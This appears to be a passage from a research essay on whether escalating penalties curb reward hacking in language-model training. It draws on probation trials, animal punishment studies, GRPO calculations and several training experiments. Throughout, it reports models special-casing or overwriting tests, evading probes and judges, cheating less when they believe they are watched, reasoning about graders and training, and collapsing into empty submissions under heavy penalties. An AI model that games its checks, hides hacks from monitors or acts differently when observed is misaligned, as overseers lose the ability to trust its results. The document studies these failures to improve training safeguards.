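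Arrests fell in Hawaii but not in the other counties partly because ordinary probation differed. It ended in revocation for 31% of the comparison group in Hawaii's pilot, but for only 9% and 13% in two of the four other counties, so HOPE had less room to improve on it there. In at least two counties, revocation could mean as little as 90 days in prison, a much weaker threat than the rest of a sentence of several years. Oregon's probation officers could already jail people briefly without asking a judge, which is much of what HOPE offers.

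The difference in Hawaii also faded. Lattimore and colleagues cite a longer follow-up in which 42% of HOPE probationers and 47% of the others faced a new charge, a difference that could be due to chance. Revocations remained lower among HOPE probationers, at 13% compared with 27%.

Alm disputes that the trial tested HOPE. In *HOPE Probation*, a 2016 reply, he argues that the evaluators confused HOPE with a broader family of programmes based on "swift, certain, and fair" sanctions. He has since described the sanctions as support for a rehabilitative approach to probation. Lattimore and colleagues answer that the government's call for applications described a programme built on sanctions, and that the counties added it to existing services such as treatment referrals. If Alm is right, the short jail stays were not enough to produce Hawaii's results, which weakens the case for copying only the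 penalties.

Some probationers told the evaluators that punishment didn't worry them much, and one said "it's easy to fool the drug testing system". The trial didn't measure how often people cheated on the official tests. The lower rate of positive saliva tests suggests that concealment explains at most part of the improvement, unless probationers fooled those tests too.

The four-county data give little support for longer jail stays. People jailed for more days went longer before their next violation, but that time included the days in jail, when they had fewer opportunities to violate. Among people who had just failed their first test, each extra day in jail was associated with about 8% higher odds of failing the next test in Arkansas, and there was almost no relationship in the other counties. Judges may have given heavier users longer terms, so neither result shows what effect the extra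 days had.

Delaware tested a stepped programme called Decide Your Time on 400 probationers who had already failed a drug test. Half, chosen at random, started the programme with random weekly tests. After one failure they spent four days in a detention centre, then attended Saturday treatment sessions and took tests twice a week. A second failure added a 6 p.m. curfew, a third led to five days in detention, and a fourth sent them to a judge. Thirty days without a violation could return them to the first step. After 18 months, the programme had no detectable effect on drug use, arrests or completion of probation, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations.

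The Delaware trial had a poor result for graduated sanctions, but its penalties hardly grew. Detention went from four days to five, and people who behaved for a month could start the sequence again. The comparison group was on standard probation, so the trial tested the whole program rather than escalation alone. Neither the Delaware trial nor the HOPE trials included a group whose jail terms stayed the same after each violation.

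### Shocks that increase gradually

Psychologists have compared gradual and sudden punishment more directly in animals. In *Learning Resistance to Pain and Fear* (1960), Neal Miller trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food, then gave them electric shocks at the end of it. For some rats, the shocks began weak and grew stronger over many runs. Others got the strong shock with no buildup. When both groups received the same strong shock, the rats that had started with weak shocks ran much faster than the others.

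Miller also gave some rats a similar series of increasing shocks away from the alley. These shocks did much less to keep them running later, so getting used to pain doesn't fully explain the effect. The rats shocked in the alley had received food after each tolerable shock and had learned to carry on through it.

*Punishment*, a 1966 handbook chapter by Nathan Azrin and William Holz, reviews their own research and that of others. In a typical experiment, a hungry pigeon pecks a key that occasionally delivers grain, and each peck also produces a brief shock. A fairly strong shock can stop the pecking if it starts at full strength, but the pigeon often keeps pecking if the experimenter builds up to that strength in small steps. Azrin and Holz therefore advised introducing punishment at full intensity and delivering it immediately after every response.

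Their first piece of advice was to make sure that the animal can't escape the punishment without giving up the punished behaviour. One rat, which received shocks through the metal floor when it pressed a lever for food, learned to press the lever while lying on its back. Its fur insulated it from the shocks, so it went on eating. This is a close physical parallel to a model concealing its reward hacking, although the shocks were not set to grow with each repetition.

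These experiments suggest that starting with a small penalty is risky, but they differ from an escalating penalty in several ways. The experimenter usually raised the shock on a timetable, whether or not the animal had repeated the punished behavior. By the time of the comparison, animals in the gradual condition had also received more shocks, and more food alongside them. Pigeons can't be told what the next shock will be, so the studies don't measure any deterrent effect of knowing the schedule. In that respect, the animals are more like a policy in training than an agent that can read its record. A numerical deduction doesn't hurt, however, so the parallel depends on whether a policy that is still rewarded despite small penalties becomes harder to change later.

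### Certainty, starting severity and growth

The experiments on rats and pigeons suggest that the first penalty should be large, while Hawaii's judges found no benefit in making it larger. Both could be true. A hungry animal wants the food more than it wants to avoid a weak shock, so it keeps going and learns to tolerate stronger ones. A week in jail may already be enough to deter anyone whom jail can deter, in which case five more weeks would add nothing. If so, the first penalty has to outweigh the gain from the offence, but there is little point in making it much larger.

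Frequent drug testing with reliable penalties reduced drug use in Hawaii and in the four counties taken together, but not in Delaware. Missed appointments fell clearly only in Hawaii and Oregon, and arrests didn't reliably fall. For reward hacking, this suggests that penalising a detectable hack every time it occurs might reduce that hack without making the model more honest elsewhere.

Penalties that grow with repetition have the least support. They did better than a strict alternative only in the shared-resource game, and results from the two-stage game supported the reverse. Laboratory games usually involve small payments and last an hour or two, which limits how much a bad record can hurt a player. In a two-stage game, a penalty can also grow only once. Rising penalties that work by threatening people's future would therefore look weaker there than they might for an agent with thousands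 of tasks ahead. But an experiment with that many decisions would also give the agent far longer to practise avoiding detection.

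## What a growing penalty does inside a training algorithm

Unlike people and pigeons, a policy in training does not remember earlier punishments when it chooses what to do, because each rollout starts from a fresh prompt and only the trainer has the record. The effect of an escalating penalty therefore depends on whether the prompt shows the count of earlier offences and on how the training algorithm turns a reward deduction into an update. The results below on counts and on GRPO are derived from the update rules, not from experiments.

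### When the model cannot see the count

Suppose a trainer keeps a separate record for each problem, and penalties start at 1 and double with each detected hack. In one training step, the monitor catches the policy hacking four problems with zero, one, two and three earlier detections, so the deductions are 1, 2, 4 and 8. If nothing in the prompts reveals a problem's record, the policy can't learn to treat the problems differently based on their records. On average, the deductions discourage hacking as much as a flat penalty of 3.75 would.

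More generally, if a hack earns g and the chance of detection is p, the average reward for hacking at training step t is

g − p·F̄_t

where F̄_t is the average penalty for a hack detected at that step. The record affects training only through this average. As detections accumulate, the average rises, so the schedule acts like a flat penalty that drifts upward. A trainer could get much the same effect without any records, by raising a flat penalty on a timetable.

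The equivalence is exact only if updates are proportional to rewards, which isn't true of standard GRPO. It also assumes that the policy can't predict the count, which may be false. If hard problems have the longest records, for example, the policy could learn that hacking is penalized more on problems that look hard.

The early steps matter most under a hidden count. While p·F̄_t is too small to make hacking worse than honest work, each update makes the hack more likely, so the larger penalties that come later have to undo a stronger habit. Miller's rats were in a similar position because they had received food after each tolerable shock.

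### When the count is in the prompt

A trainer could instead state the number of earlier violations in each prompt. The policy can then behave differently at each count.

Suppose a hack earns 1, honest work earns 0.3 on average, and the monitor catches 80% of hacks. The penalty is 0.25 for the first detected hack and doubles with each further detection. Hacking then earns an average of 0.8 with a clean record, 0.6 after one detection and 0.2 after two. Training would teach the policy to hack until it has been caught twice and to work honestly after that. A deployed agent normally starts with a clean record, so this policy would start by hacking.

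The higher penalty for a later offence does nothing to discourage the first one here, because the next task is a separate rollout with its own reward. The trainer could join many tasks into one long episode and reward the total, so that the higher penalties a hack leads to would count against it. That wouldn't help in this example, because hacking is still worthwhile at the first two penalty levels and a long record doesn't reduce the reward for honest work. The best plan is therefore to hack until the penalty rises past the second level, which takes 2.5 hacks on average. If the policy could also hide its hacks, it could stay at the lower levels for longer, as the agent choosing between open hacking, hidden hacking and honest work did.

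A first penalty above 0.875 would make honest work better at every count, but then the penalty wouldn't need to grow. The trainer would also have to check how the policy behaves at high counts. Once hacking becomes rare, few rollouts have high counts, so training has little effect on behaviour there. Writing invented high counts into some prompts would fix this lack of training.

### A GRPO group of eight

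GRPO calculates a rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's own reward. The standard version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes similar rollouts more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

For example, a group of eight rollouts might contain two honest passes that earn 1, four honest failures that earn 0 and two detected hacks that earn 1 − λ. At λ = 2, the hacks earn −1, the group average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Each honest pass has an advantage of 1 ÷ 0.71, or 1.41, and each hack −1.41.

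| Penalty weight λ | Advantage of a hack | Advantage of an honest pass | Advantage of an honest failure | Gap between honest pass and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 | 2.41 |
| 1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 2 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| 10 | −1.72 | +0.74 | +0.49 | 0.25 |
| 100 | −1.73 | +0.59 | +0.57 | 0.02 |

At λ = 0.5, training still reinforces the hack. The hack's advantage turns negative at about λ = 0.67 and falls to −1.41 at λ = 2. Raising the penalty from 2 to 100 only lowers the advantage to −1.73. With two hacks in a group of eight, no penalty can push it below −√3 (about −1.73), because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation by which GRPO divides.

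A very large penalty weakens what the model learns from honest rollouts. The model learns to solve the problem from the gap in advantage between passing and failing, and that gap almost disappears at λ = 100. Above λ = 2, honest failures have a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely too. Both effects last only while groups contain detected hacks, because the gap is its usual size in a group without any.

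The problem returns when the monitor flags honest work. Suppose a group has two honest passes and six honest failures, and the monitor wrongly flags one of the passes. At λ = 1, the flagged pass earns 0, the same as a failure, and has an advantage of −0.38. At λ = 10, its advantage falls to −2.63, while each failure has an advantage of +0.33. Once real hacks are rare, most flags may be false alarms, and a penalty that has grown large by then would mostly punish good work.

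On a hard problem, a group may contain no honest passes. If it has six detected hacks and two honest failures, there are only two different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them. For any λ above 1, each hack has an advantage of −0.58 and each failure +1.73, so a penalty of 1.01 has the same effect as a penalty of 1,000. For any λ below 1, the signs are reversed, and training reinforces the hacks as strongly as it would with no penalty. Escalating the penalty therefore affects training on this group only when it raises λ past 1.

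If all eight rollouts in a group hack and the monitor catches them all, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero. A penalty of any size then has no effect, because the group contains no honest attempt to compare with the hacks. With groups of 16, the size Wong and colleagues use, a policy that hacks 80% of the time on a problem produces an all-hack group about 3% of the time. At a hack rate of 95%, this rises to 44%. A schedule that starts too low can therefore let a hack spread until many groups contain no honest attempts, and later, heavier penalties have little effect.

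The result is worse if the monitor misses one of the eight hacks. The missed hack then has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38, whatever the size of the penalty. If the monitor missed it by chance, these effects cancel out over many groups. If the monitor tends to miss that form of hack, the update makes that form more likely.

### Large penalties and poor detection

In Becker's account of deterrence, a larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. Dividing by the standard deviation limits how much a larger penalty can compensate.

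Return to the group with two honest passes, four honest failures and two hacks, and suppose the monitor catches only 10% of hacks. It misses both of them 81% of the time, and each then has an advantage of +1.00. It catches exactly one 18% of the time. With an extremely large penalty, the caught hack then has an advantage of −2.65 and the missed one +0.38, for an average of −1.13. It catches both 1% of the time, and each has −1.73. The average advantage of a hack is therefore

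0.81 × 1.00 + 0.18 × (−1.13) + 0.01 × (−1.73) ≈ +0.59

So training keeps making the hack more likely, however large the penalty is. In this group, the monitor would have to catch about 26% of hacks before any penalty could turn the average negative.

The trainer can leave out the division, as some versions of GRPO do. A detected hack in the original example then has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.75λ, which is −1 at λ = 2, −7 at 10 and −74.5 at 100. The gap between an honest pass and an honest failure stays at 1 for every λ. With 10% detection, a penalty above about 6.7 is now enough to discourage hacking on average.

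Larger penalties then also produce larger updates, which can make training unstable. Trainers commonly cap an update's size by scaling down the whole update, which shrinks the signal from honest rollouts as well as from hacks. The cap can therefore bring back the problem that leaving out the division was meant to solve.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The closest established method to an escalating penalty comes from constrained optimisation. The trainer sets a tolerated rate of hacking and looks for the policy with the highest task reward that stays within it. The penalty weight λ is then called a Lagrange multiplier, and the trainer updates it after each training step:

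λ ← max(0, λ + η(detected hack rate − tolerated rate))

Here η is a small number that controls how fast λ changes. When the monitor flags more rollouts than the trainer tolerates, λ rises, and when it flags fewer, λ falls, but never below zero.

If the tolerated rate is zero, this rule makes λ a running total of detected hacks. It never falls, and each detected hack raises it by the same amount, which is η/256 with 256 rollouts per step. The multiplier is then an escalating penalty applied to the whole policy. If the tolerated rate is above zero, λ also falls after any step in which the detected rate is below it.

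The main difficulty is that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy's behaviour, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. The multiplier is too low while violations are common, then overshoots and makes the policy overly cautious.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the monitor flags 30% of rollouts, the trainer tolerates 2%, η is 0.1, and hacking no longer increases the net reward once λ reaches 1. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.028 per step and reaches 1 after about 36 steps. Suppose the policy then takes another 40 steps to unlearn the hack, with the flagged share falling steadily to zero. λ keeps rising for most of that time and peaks at about 1.5. It then falls by only 0.002 per step, so it stays above 1 for roughly another 260 steps.

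In a 400-step run like those of Wong and colleagues, λ would drop below 1 again at around step 340. If the policy still hacks occasionally at that point, training starts rewarding those attempts again, and λ has to climb a second time. Hacking doesn't return if the policy has stopped trying it altogether, because there is nothing to reinforce. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes this pattern of repeatedly breaking and meeting the limit as a common problem in constrained training.

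They analyse a remedy that adds a term for the latest change in the violation rate:

ω × (current rate − previous rate)

The number ω sets the strength of this correction. While violations are falling, the correction is negative and slows the rise in λ. In the example, with ω = 1, λ would peak at about 1.3 instead of 1.5. If hacking came back and the flagged share jumped by ten percentage points, the correction would add 0.1 to λ at once, whereas the basic rule would add less than 0.01. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that this method reaches the same solutions as the older augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. They also show that a larger ω reduces the swings but can make the optimisation problem harder to solve.

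The older method often includes something closer to punishing a repeat offender. The weight on the squared penalty never falls, and a common rule raises it whenever violations haven't shrunk enough since the last round. Escalation therefore depends on a failure to improve, as with the EPA's heavier fines for plants that haven't fixed their violations. A penalty based on a simple count of offences would keep rising even as the hack became less frequent.

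A trainer would probably also want to cap λ. Suppose the policy never hacks but the monitor wrongly flags 5% of its work. If the tolerated rate is 2%, λ rises by 0.003 per step and keeps rising unless the policy learns to avoid innocent behaviour that the monitor mistakes for hacking. Setting the tolerated rate above the false-alarm rate prevents this but allows some real hacking. In the GRPO group of eight, a cap of 2 would keep nearly all the useful pressure on the hack without giving honest failures a positive advantage.

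### Fixed and adaptive penalties compared

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed penalty with a Lagrange multiplier on language models that had already learned to exploit their reward. The models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences grades their answers. Some had learned to write long answers, and others to refuse harmless requests. In a third setting, the team used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality and measured how far the proxy score used in training exceeded it.

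The team first trained a network to distinguish a trained model's responses from those of the version before that training, and used the network's score to estimate what the training had rewarded. They then split the score into features and labelled the ones that contributed unusually strongly to known examples of hacking as hacking features, which divided the reward into a clean part and a hacking part. One method ignored the hacking part, another subtracted a fixed multiple of it, and the adaptive method used a multiplier to keep it below a ceiling, typically 10 to 20% of its original level.

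| Outcome | Original model | Hacking part ignored | Fixed penalty | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality score | 3.52 | 4.21 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Proxy score minus true quality | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Responses both longer and worse than alternatives | 42% | 21% | 16% | 15% |
| Win rate against other responses of the same length | 50.0% | 63.5% | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
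| Refusals of harmful requests | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

The fixed and adaptive penalties did about equally well. Each was slightly ahead on some measures, but the results have no error margins, so these small differences could be chance. Beigi and colleagues also rank the two as roughly equal. The adaptive penalty has the practical advantage that nobody needs to choose its size by hand, although the trainer still has to choose its ceiling and how fast it adjusts.

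Ignoring the hacking part narrowed the gap between proxy score and true quality about 85% as much as the fixed penalty did. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer rewarding the hack, and punishing it added a little more. In the earlier formula, ignoring the hacking part resembles setting λ = 1, where a detected hack earns nothing, and the fixed penalty resembles setting λ above 1.

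The comparison tests escalation only indirectly, because a multiplier can fall as well as rise. It also used PPO, which doesn't compare rollouts within a group, so the GRPO calculations above don't directly apply. Still, if a penalty that responds to continued hacking had a large advantage over a well-chosen fixed one, that advantage should have appeared here.

### The blind spot

A multiplier responds only to hacking that the trainer can measure. Beigi and colleagues say their method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of a hack to identify its features, which limits its use against hacks nobody has anticipated.

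Suppose the true hack rate is 15%, the monitor catches one hack in ten, and the trainer tolerates 2%. The measured rate is 1.5%, which is under the limit, so the penalty falls while the policy hacks on about one task in seven. With η at 0.1, λ would fall by only about 0.2 over 400 steps, so the decline matters less than the fact that λ doesn't rise.

If there are no false alarms, λ stops changing when the true hack rate equals the tolerated rate divided by the chance of detection. With a tolerance of 2%, that means a true rate of 2.5% if the monitor catches 80% of hacks, and 20% if it catches 10%. At 2% detection, the policy could hack on every task without λ rising. Concealment therefore allows more hacking under the same limit.

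A penalty that counts detections and never falls wouldn't relax like this, but the trainer would still need an independent estimate of what share of hacks the monitor misses. In this example, careful review of 200 randomly chosen rollouts would find about 30 hacks, compared with the three the monitor had flagged. Dividing the measured rate by the estimated chance of detection would then give the correct rate of 15% for the multiplier to use. The estimate would need regular updates, since the chance of detection can fall as the policy changes.

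### Do models anticipate training penalties?

The calculations so far don't require a model to recognize that it is in training. But some models reason about how their work will be graded, and a few have considered how training will change them. This reasoning could change what they do before any penalty applies.

In a March 2026 post, OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's story. Such reasoning became more common during a part of o3's training that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to answer questions without using code. It reasoned that using code might carry no penalty but that its overseers could see the code run, and it decided to obey. In another, it had to send a safety board a copy of answers it had given privately, and it reasoned about whether a hidden evaluation would penalise any changes to them.

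Later safety training didn't reliably remove metagaming. On an impossible coding task, the share of attempts with metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test of whether the model would falsify logs, that share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had better motives after the training or had stopped writing down its reasoning.

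A model's behaviour can change a great deal depending on what it has learned the grader rewards. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), reports a result from a study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, in which a late checkpoint of o3 had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish its task. The model broke its promise 87% of the time when fine-tuning had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had been taught that the grader rewarded honesty.

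Not every model trained by reinforcement learning responds this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after such training, and found no comparable effect. So a trainer shouldn't assume that announcing a higher penalty will change what a policy does.

Behaviour can also depend on whether a model thinks someone is measuring it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative. A visible count of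 past violations might have a similar effect, because the model could infer from it that someone is watching.

These examples concern the current task. A penalty that escalates across separate rollouts would deter a first offence only if the model cared about what happens in later rollouts. The classic reward-seeker described by Redwood Research doesn't care about them, but other models sometimes reason that far ahead.

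In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. They found this while reading transcripts for the safety organisation Apollo Research. Nobody had prompted the model to think about this, and the tasks didn't mention training. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

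OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and at other times reasoned about the risk and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes wrote requests for its outputs to be left out of training or for a rollout to receive a negative reward.

None of these models was reasoning about a penalty that grows with each offence. But a model that reasons about future updates could in principle infer that a detected hack now would increase the penalty for later hacks, and avoid hacking for that reason.

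In training, that kind of deterrence may leave the model's inclination to hack in place. If the model doesn't hack because it expects a penalty, there are no hacks to penalise, and a multiplier based on the measured rate of hacking would fall towards zero. The trainer would see the same figures as if the model had become honest, and the difference might appear only after deployment, when the model no longer expected the penalty.

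## Training experiments on the size and persistence of penalties

Several teams have trained language models under penalties of different sizes and measured how much hacking remained. Jiang and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.5 to 10, and *Countdown-Code* compared deductions of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Wu and Tang (2026) also varied penalty strength in *From Rebound to Remedy*. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* kept the weight constant but changed what it penalised during training.

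None of these experiments raised the penalty each time a model repeated a hack, and no other published training experiment appears to have done so. Beigi and colleagues came closest, with a penalty multiplier that rises while average hacking exceeds a ceiling. It did about as well as a fixed penalty. The evidence on whether penalties should grow is therefore indirect. It covers how large a penalty has to be, what goes wrong when it is larger, and whether hacking returns while the penalty stays the same.

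### Penalty weights from 0.5 to 10

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems for 120 steps, with eight rollouts of one problem at each step. The model could see the test file but not edit it, so it cheated by printing the expected answers or adding special cases for the visible inputs. The prompt permitted this and described printing the expected outputs as success. Under a neutral prompt, the model took such shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 rollouts. The experiment therefore measures how well penalties restrain a model that has been allowed to cheat, and its rates don't indicate how often models cheat unprompted.

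Every 20 steps, the team evaluated the model on 60 new problems, and a second language model judged whether each passing solution was honest. The table shows the average results over steps 20 to 120. The "ordinary" training problems have correct tests. The "mixed" set adds versions whose visible tests expect a wrong answer, so the model can pass them only by cheating.

| Penalty weight λ | Training problems | Cheating share of passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt |
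|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 82–91% | 5–8% |
| 0.5 | Mixed | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | Mixed | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | Ordinary | 2–3% | 29–32% |
| 10 | Both | 1–5% | 27–31% |

A penalty weight of 0.5 had almost no effect on cheating, while a weight of 2 nearly eliminated it. The problem set also changed between weights 1 and 2, which could explain part of the drop, but probably not much, because the two sets gave similar results at a weight of 10. Raising the weight from 2 to 10 made no clear difference, which is expected because GRPO limits the effect of large deductions. The larger Qwen3-14B responded similarly at a weight of 10, with cheating falling from 96% of passes to 4%.

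### How large is large enough

Under the reward R − λψ, with a perfect monitor, a passing hack and an honest failure would earn the same at λ = 1. At that weight, the real monitor gave passing hacks an average score of 0.89 and honest failures 0.05, so on average a hack earned 0.11 and an honest failure −0.05. On these scores, λ has to exceed about 1.2 for a hack to earn less than an honest failure.

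This explains why some cheating survived at λ = 1, but not why it later declined. When Jiang and colleagues continued several of these runs with the same penalty, cheating fell to 0.7% of passes over steps 140 to 240 and to zero over steps 260 to 360.

A likely reason is that honest attempts sometimes succeed. If they succeed a quarter of the time, roughly the rate in these runs, they earn about 0.21 on average, compared with 0.11 for a hack. The next table applies the same rough calculation to two monitors. HACKTRACE reads the model's internal states while it writes its code. The self-report probe adds a question about whether the model responded truthfully and a fixed answer of "Yes" to the finished answer, runs the model again on this text, and reads the internal state at that point.

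| Monitor and weight | Reward for a passing hack | Average reward for an honest attempt | Cheating share, steps 20–120 | Cheating share, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACKTRACE, λ = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 81% | 95% |
| Self-report, λ = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 53% | 41% |
| HACKTRACE, λ = 1 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 30% | 1% |
| Self-report, λ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 39% | 38% |

Cheating disappeared only in the one case where honest attempts earned more reward on average than hacks. With the self-report probe at λ = 1, a hack still earned more than twice as much as an honest attempt, and cheating later rose to 51% of passes. Differences in average reward don't explain every result. At λ = 0.5, HACKTRACE penalised hacks more heavily than the self-report probe did, yet its runs cheated more. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this, and chance may have played a part, since most of the later figures come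 from five or six continued runs.

The runs at λ = 1 also show how easily a trainer could misjudge escalation. Cheating fell from 30% to almost nothing under a constant penalty, so a trainer who doubled the penalty at 30% would have seen the same fall and naturally credited the increase.

*Countdown-Code* shows that fairly small penalties can reduce hacking if honest solutions earn a high reward. Its puzzles ask the model to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, and the model can cheat by changing the target or the test file. An honest solution earns 1, and a failure earns 0. A detected hack earns 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25, after a penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. A hack therefore always earns more than an honest failure, but all three penalties still brought hacking below 20%, and larger ones reduced it further. By the same reasoning as before, a penalty of 0.25 is enough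 once the model can honestly solve three in four puzzles, and a penalty of 0.75 is enough once it can solve one in four.

The most effective measure was removing cheating examples from the training data before reinforcement learning began. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had first learned from about 15,600 example solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, cheated, which was enough for hacking to rise to between 80 and 90% during reinforcement learning when nothing discouraged it. When the researchers removed those examples and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any penalty. Filtering requires a reliable check of each example, but only once. It also makes the choice between flat and escalating penalties largely irrelevant for that hack, because the model hardly ever uses it.

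The stricter of two prompts that prohibited changes to the tests suppressed hacking quickly, but the share of puzzles the model solved fell to zero. With penalties instead of a written warning, that share recovered and kept rising. Cheating also fell on other tasks as the penalty increased. The share of passing solutions that cheated dropped from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

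### A penalty that was slightly too small

Wong, Engels and Nanda first experimented with the `run_tests()` loophole in 2025. In one run, a modest increase in the penalty would probably have helped. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps, three times for each method. Without intervention, the model ended up hacking on about 79% of test problems.

In this run, a simulated monitor was right 90% of the time and the deduction was 3.0. Hacks earned 0.8 on average, as in the earlier calculation, against 0.5 for an honest failure. At around step 50, a few hacks that the monitor missed pushed the average reward for hacking above the average for all rollouts, and training reinforced hacking. By about step 100, a fifth of all rollouts were hacks.

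The researchers calculated that a deduction of 4.0 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.10. Ignoring false alarms, any deduction above about 3.3 would have lowered it below the reward for an honest failure. An escalating penalty would have passed that threshold after a small increase, but the trainer could also have set a large enough penalty from the start by accounting for the monitor's error rate. In the other two runs with the same monitor and penalty, hacking did not become common. When the average reward for a hack is lower than for an average honest attempt but higher than for an honest failure, as it was here, the outcome can evidently depend on a few lucky rollouts.

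### Over-deterrence

The same experiments compared penalties with screening, which drops flagged rollouts from the update instead of lowering their reward. With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Under screening, the model still learned to write its own test function alongside correct solutions, since those rollouts passed legitimately and stayed in the training data. As this related behavior became more common, some real hacking also appeared.

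The researchers then made the monitor less accurate by flipping some of its verdicts at random. Penalties still stopped more hacking than screening did, but the model learned less about programming. At an average monitor accuracy of 75%, models trained with penalties solved 2.3 percentage points fewer test problems than models trained with screening, a noticeable loss given that the untrained model solved only about 12%. When the monitor wrongly flags a good solution, screening only wastes that example, but a penalty trains the model away from it. Because GRPO gives each rollout a single score, the penalty discourages everything in the solution, including the parts that were right.

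One monitor, a language-model judge, caught 85 to 95% of hacks but was right only about half the time during training, so it must have flagged a lot of innocent work. Using it as a penalty did protect against hacking, but the model missed out on much of the coding skill that training should have added. The team's 2026 workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds an environment in which a medical chatbot earns partial reward for flattering the patient. Its best interventions did about as well as training without a loophole, and hacking did not rise significantly, but the paper also stresses that results varied a lot between runs.

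The later study by Wong and colleagues used ten runs per method and again found that more accurate simulated monitors led to less hacking and better performance. Real monitors did much worse than their accuracy suggested, because the model learned to evade them. Most runs penalised by a probe or a judge still ended in hacking, and the model trained against the probe solved slightly fewer problems than it had before any training. The 2025 probe had almost eliminated hacking, probably because its training data included examples of the same loophole, whereas the later probe was trained on unrelated data. A new probe trained on examples of the loophole suppressed hacking again.

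The clearest case of over-deterrence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who continued ten pairs of runs at λ = 10. In each pair, one run used HACKTRACE and the other used the self-report probe.

| Step | Honest passes, HACKTRACE | Honest passes, self-report | Empty solutions, HACKTRACE | Empty solutions, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24% | 19% | 26% | 41% |
| 240 | 27% | 7% | 17% | 74% |
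| 360 | 22% | 2% | 21% | 90% |

Cheating was close to zero under both monitors, but under the self-report probe, the model had mostly stopped submitting code. Without a penalty, it submitted no empty solutions at step 120. A trainer who tracked only the hacking rate would have rated the two monitors equally successful.

The self-report probe rarely raised outright false alarms, giving only 2.9% of honest passing solutions a score of 0.5 or more. But it gave nearly all of them a small suspicion score, averaging about 0.2, which a weight of 10 turned into a deduction of 2.0. Since a pass was worth 1, honest passing solutions received a negative reward on average. This is the outcome predicted for an agent that can decline tasks, where a large enough penalty makes refusing the safest choice.

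At λ = 2, the same probe deducted only about 0.3 from honest passes at first and 0.75 later. The model kept working, and honest passes made up 17% of attempts over steps 260 to 360, compared with 22% under HACKTRACE. That difference could be due to chance. Letting the weight grow from 2 to 10 would have reduced cheating almost no further, and the probe's flaw, which was tolerable at 2, would have caused a collapse.

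Better monitoring also prevented the collapse. After Jiang and colleagues retrained the self-report probe on more complete labels, honest passes stayed at 26% over the same late steps, even at λ = 10. Ignoring scores below 0.5 also helped, keeping honest passes at 17% instead of 6%, though cheating then accounted for about 5% of passing solutions. Even with HACKTRACE, one of ten runs at this weight ended with 98% of solutions empty.

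### Hacking that stops and returns

Escalating penalties are meant for an offender who stops for a while and then starts again. Wu and Tang found this pattern of reward hacking in training runs that had no penalty.

They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems with the `run_tests()` loophole and the same rewards that Wong and colleagues used. In roughly the first ten steps, many rollouts replaced the test function, but the replacements contained real checks that the models' own solutions failed. Because the hack earned no extra reward, it became rarer, and for about 15 steps the models mostly tried to solve the problems but seldom succeeded. From around step 25, they went back to replacing the test function, this time with print statements that checked nothing, and hacking became the main behavior. The pattern appeared in all five runs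 of each model.

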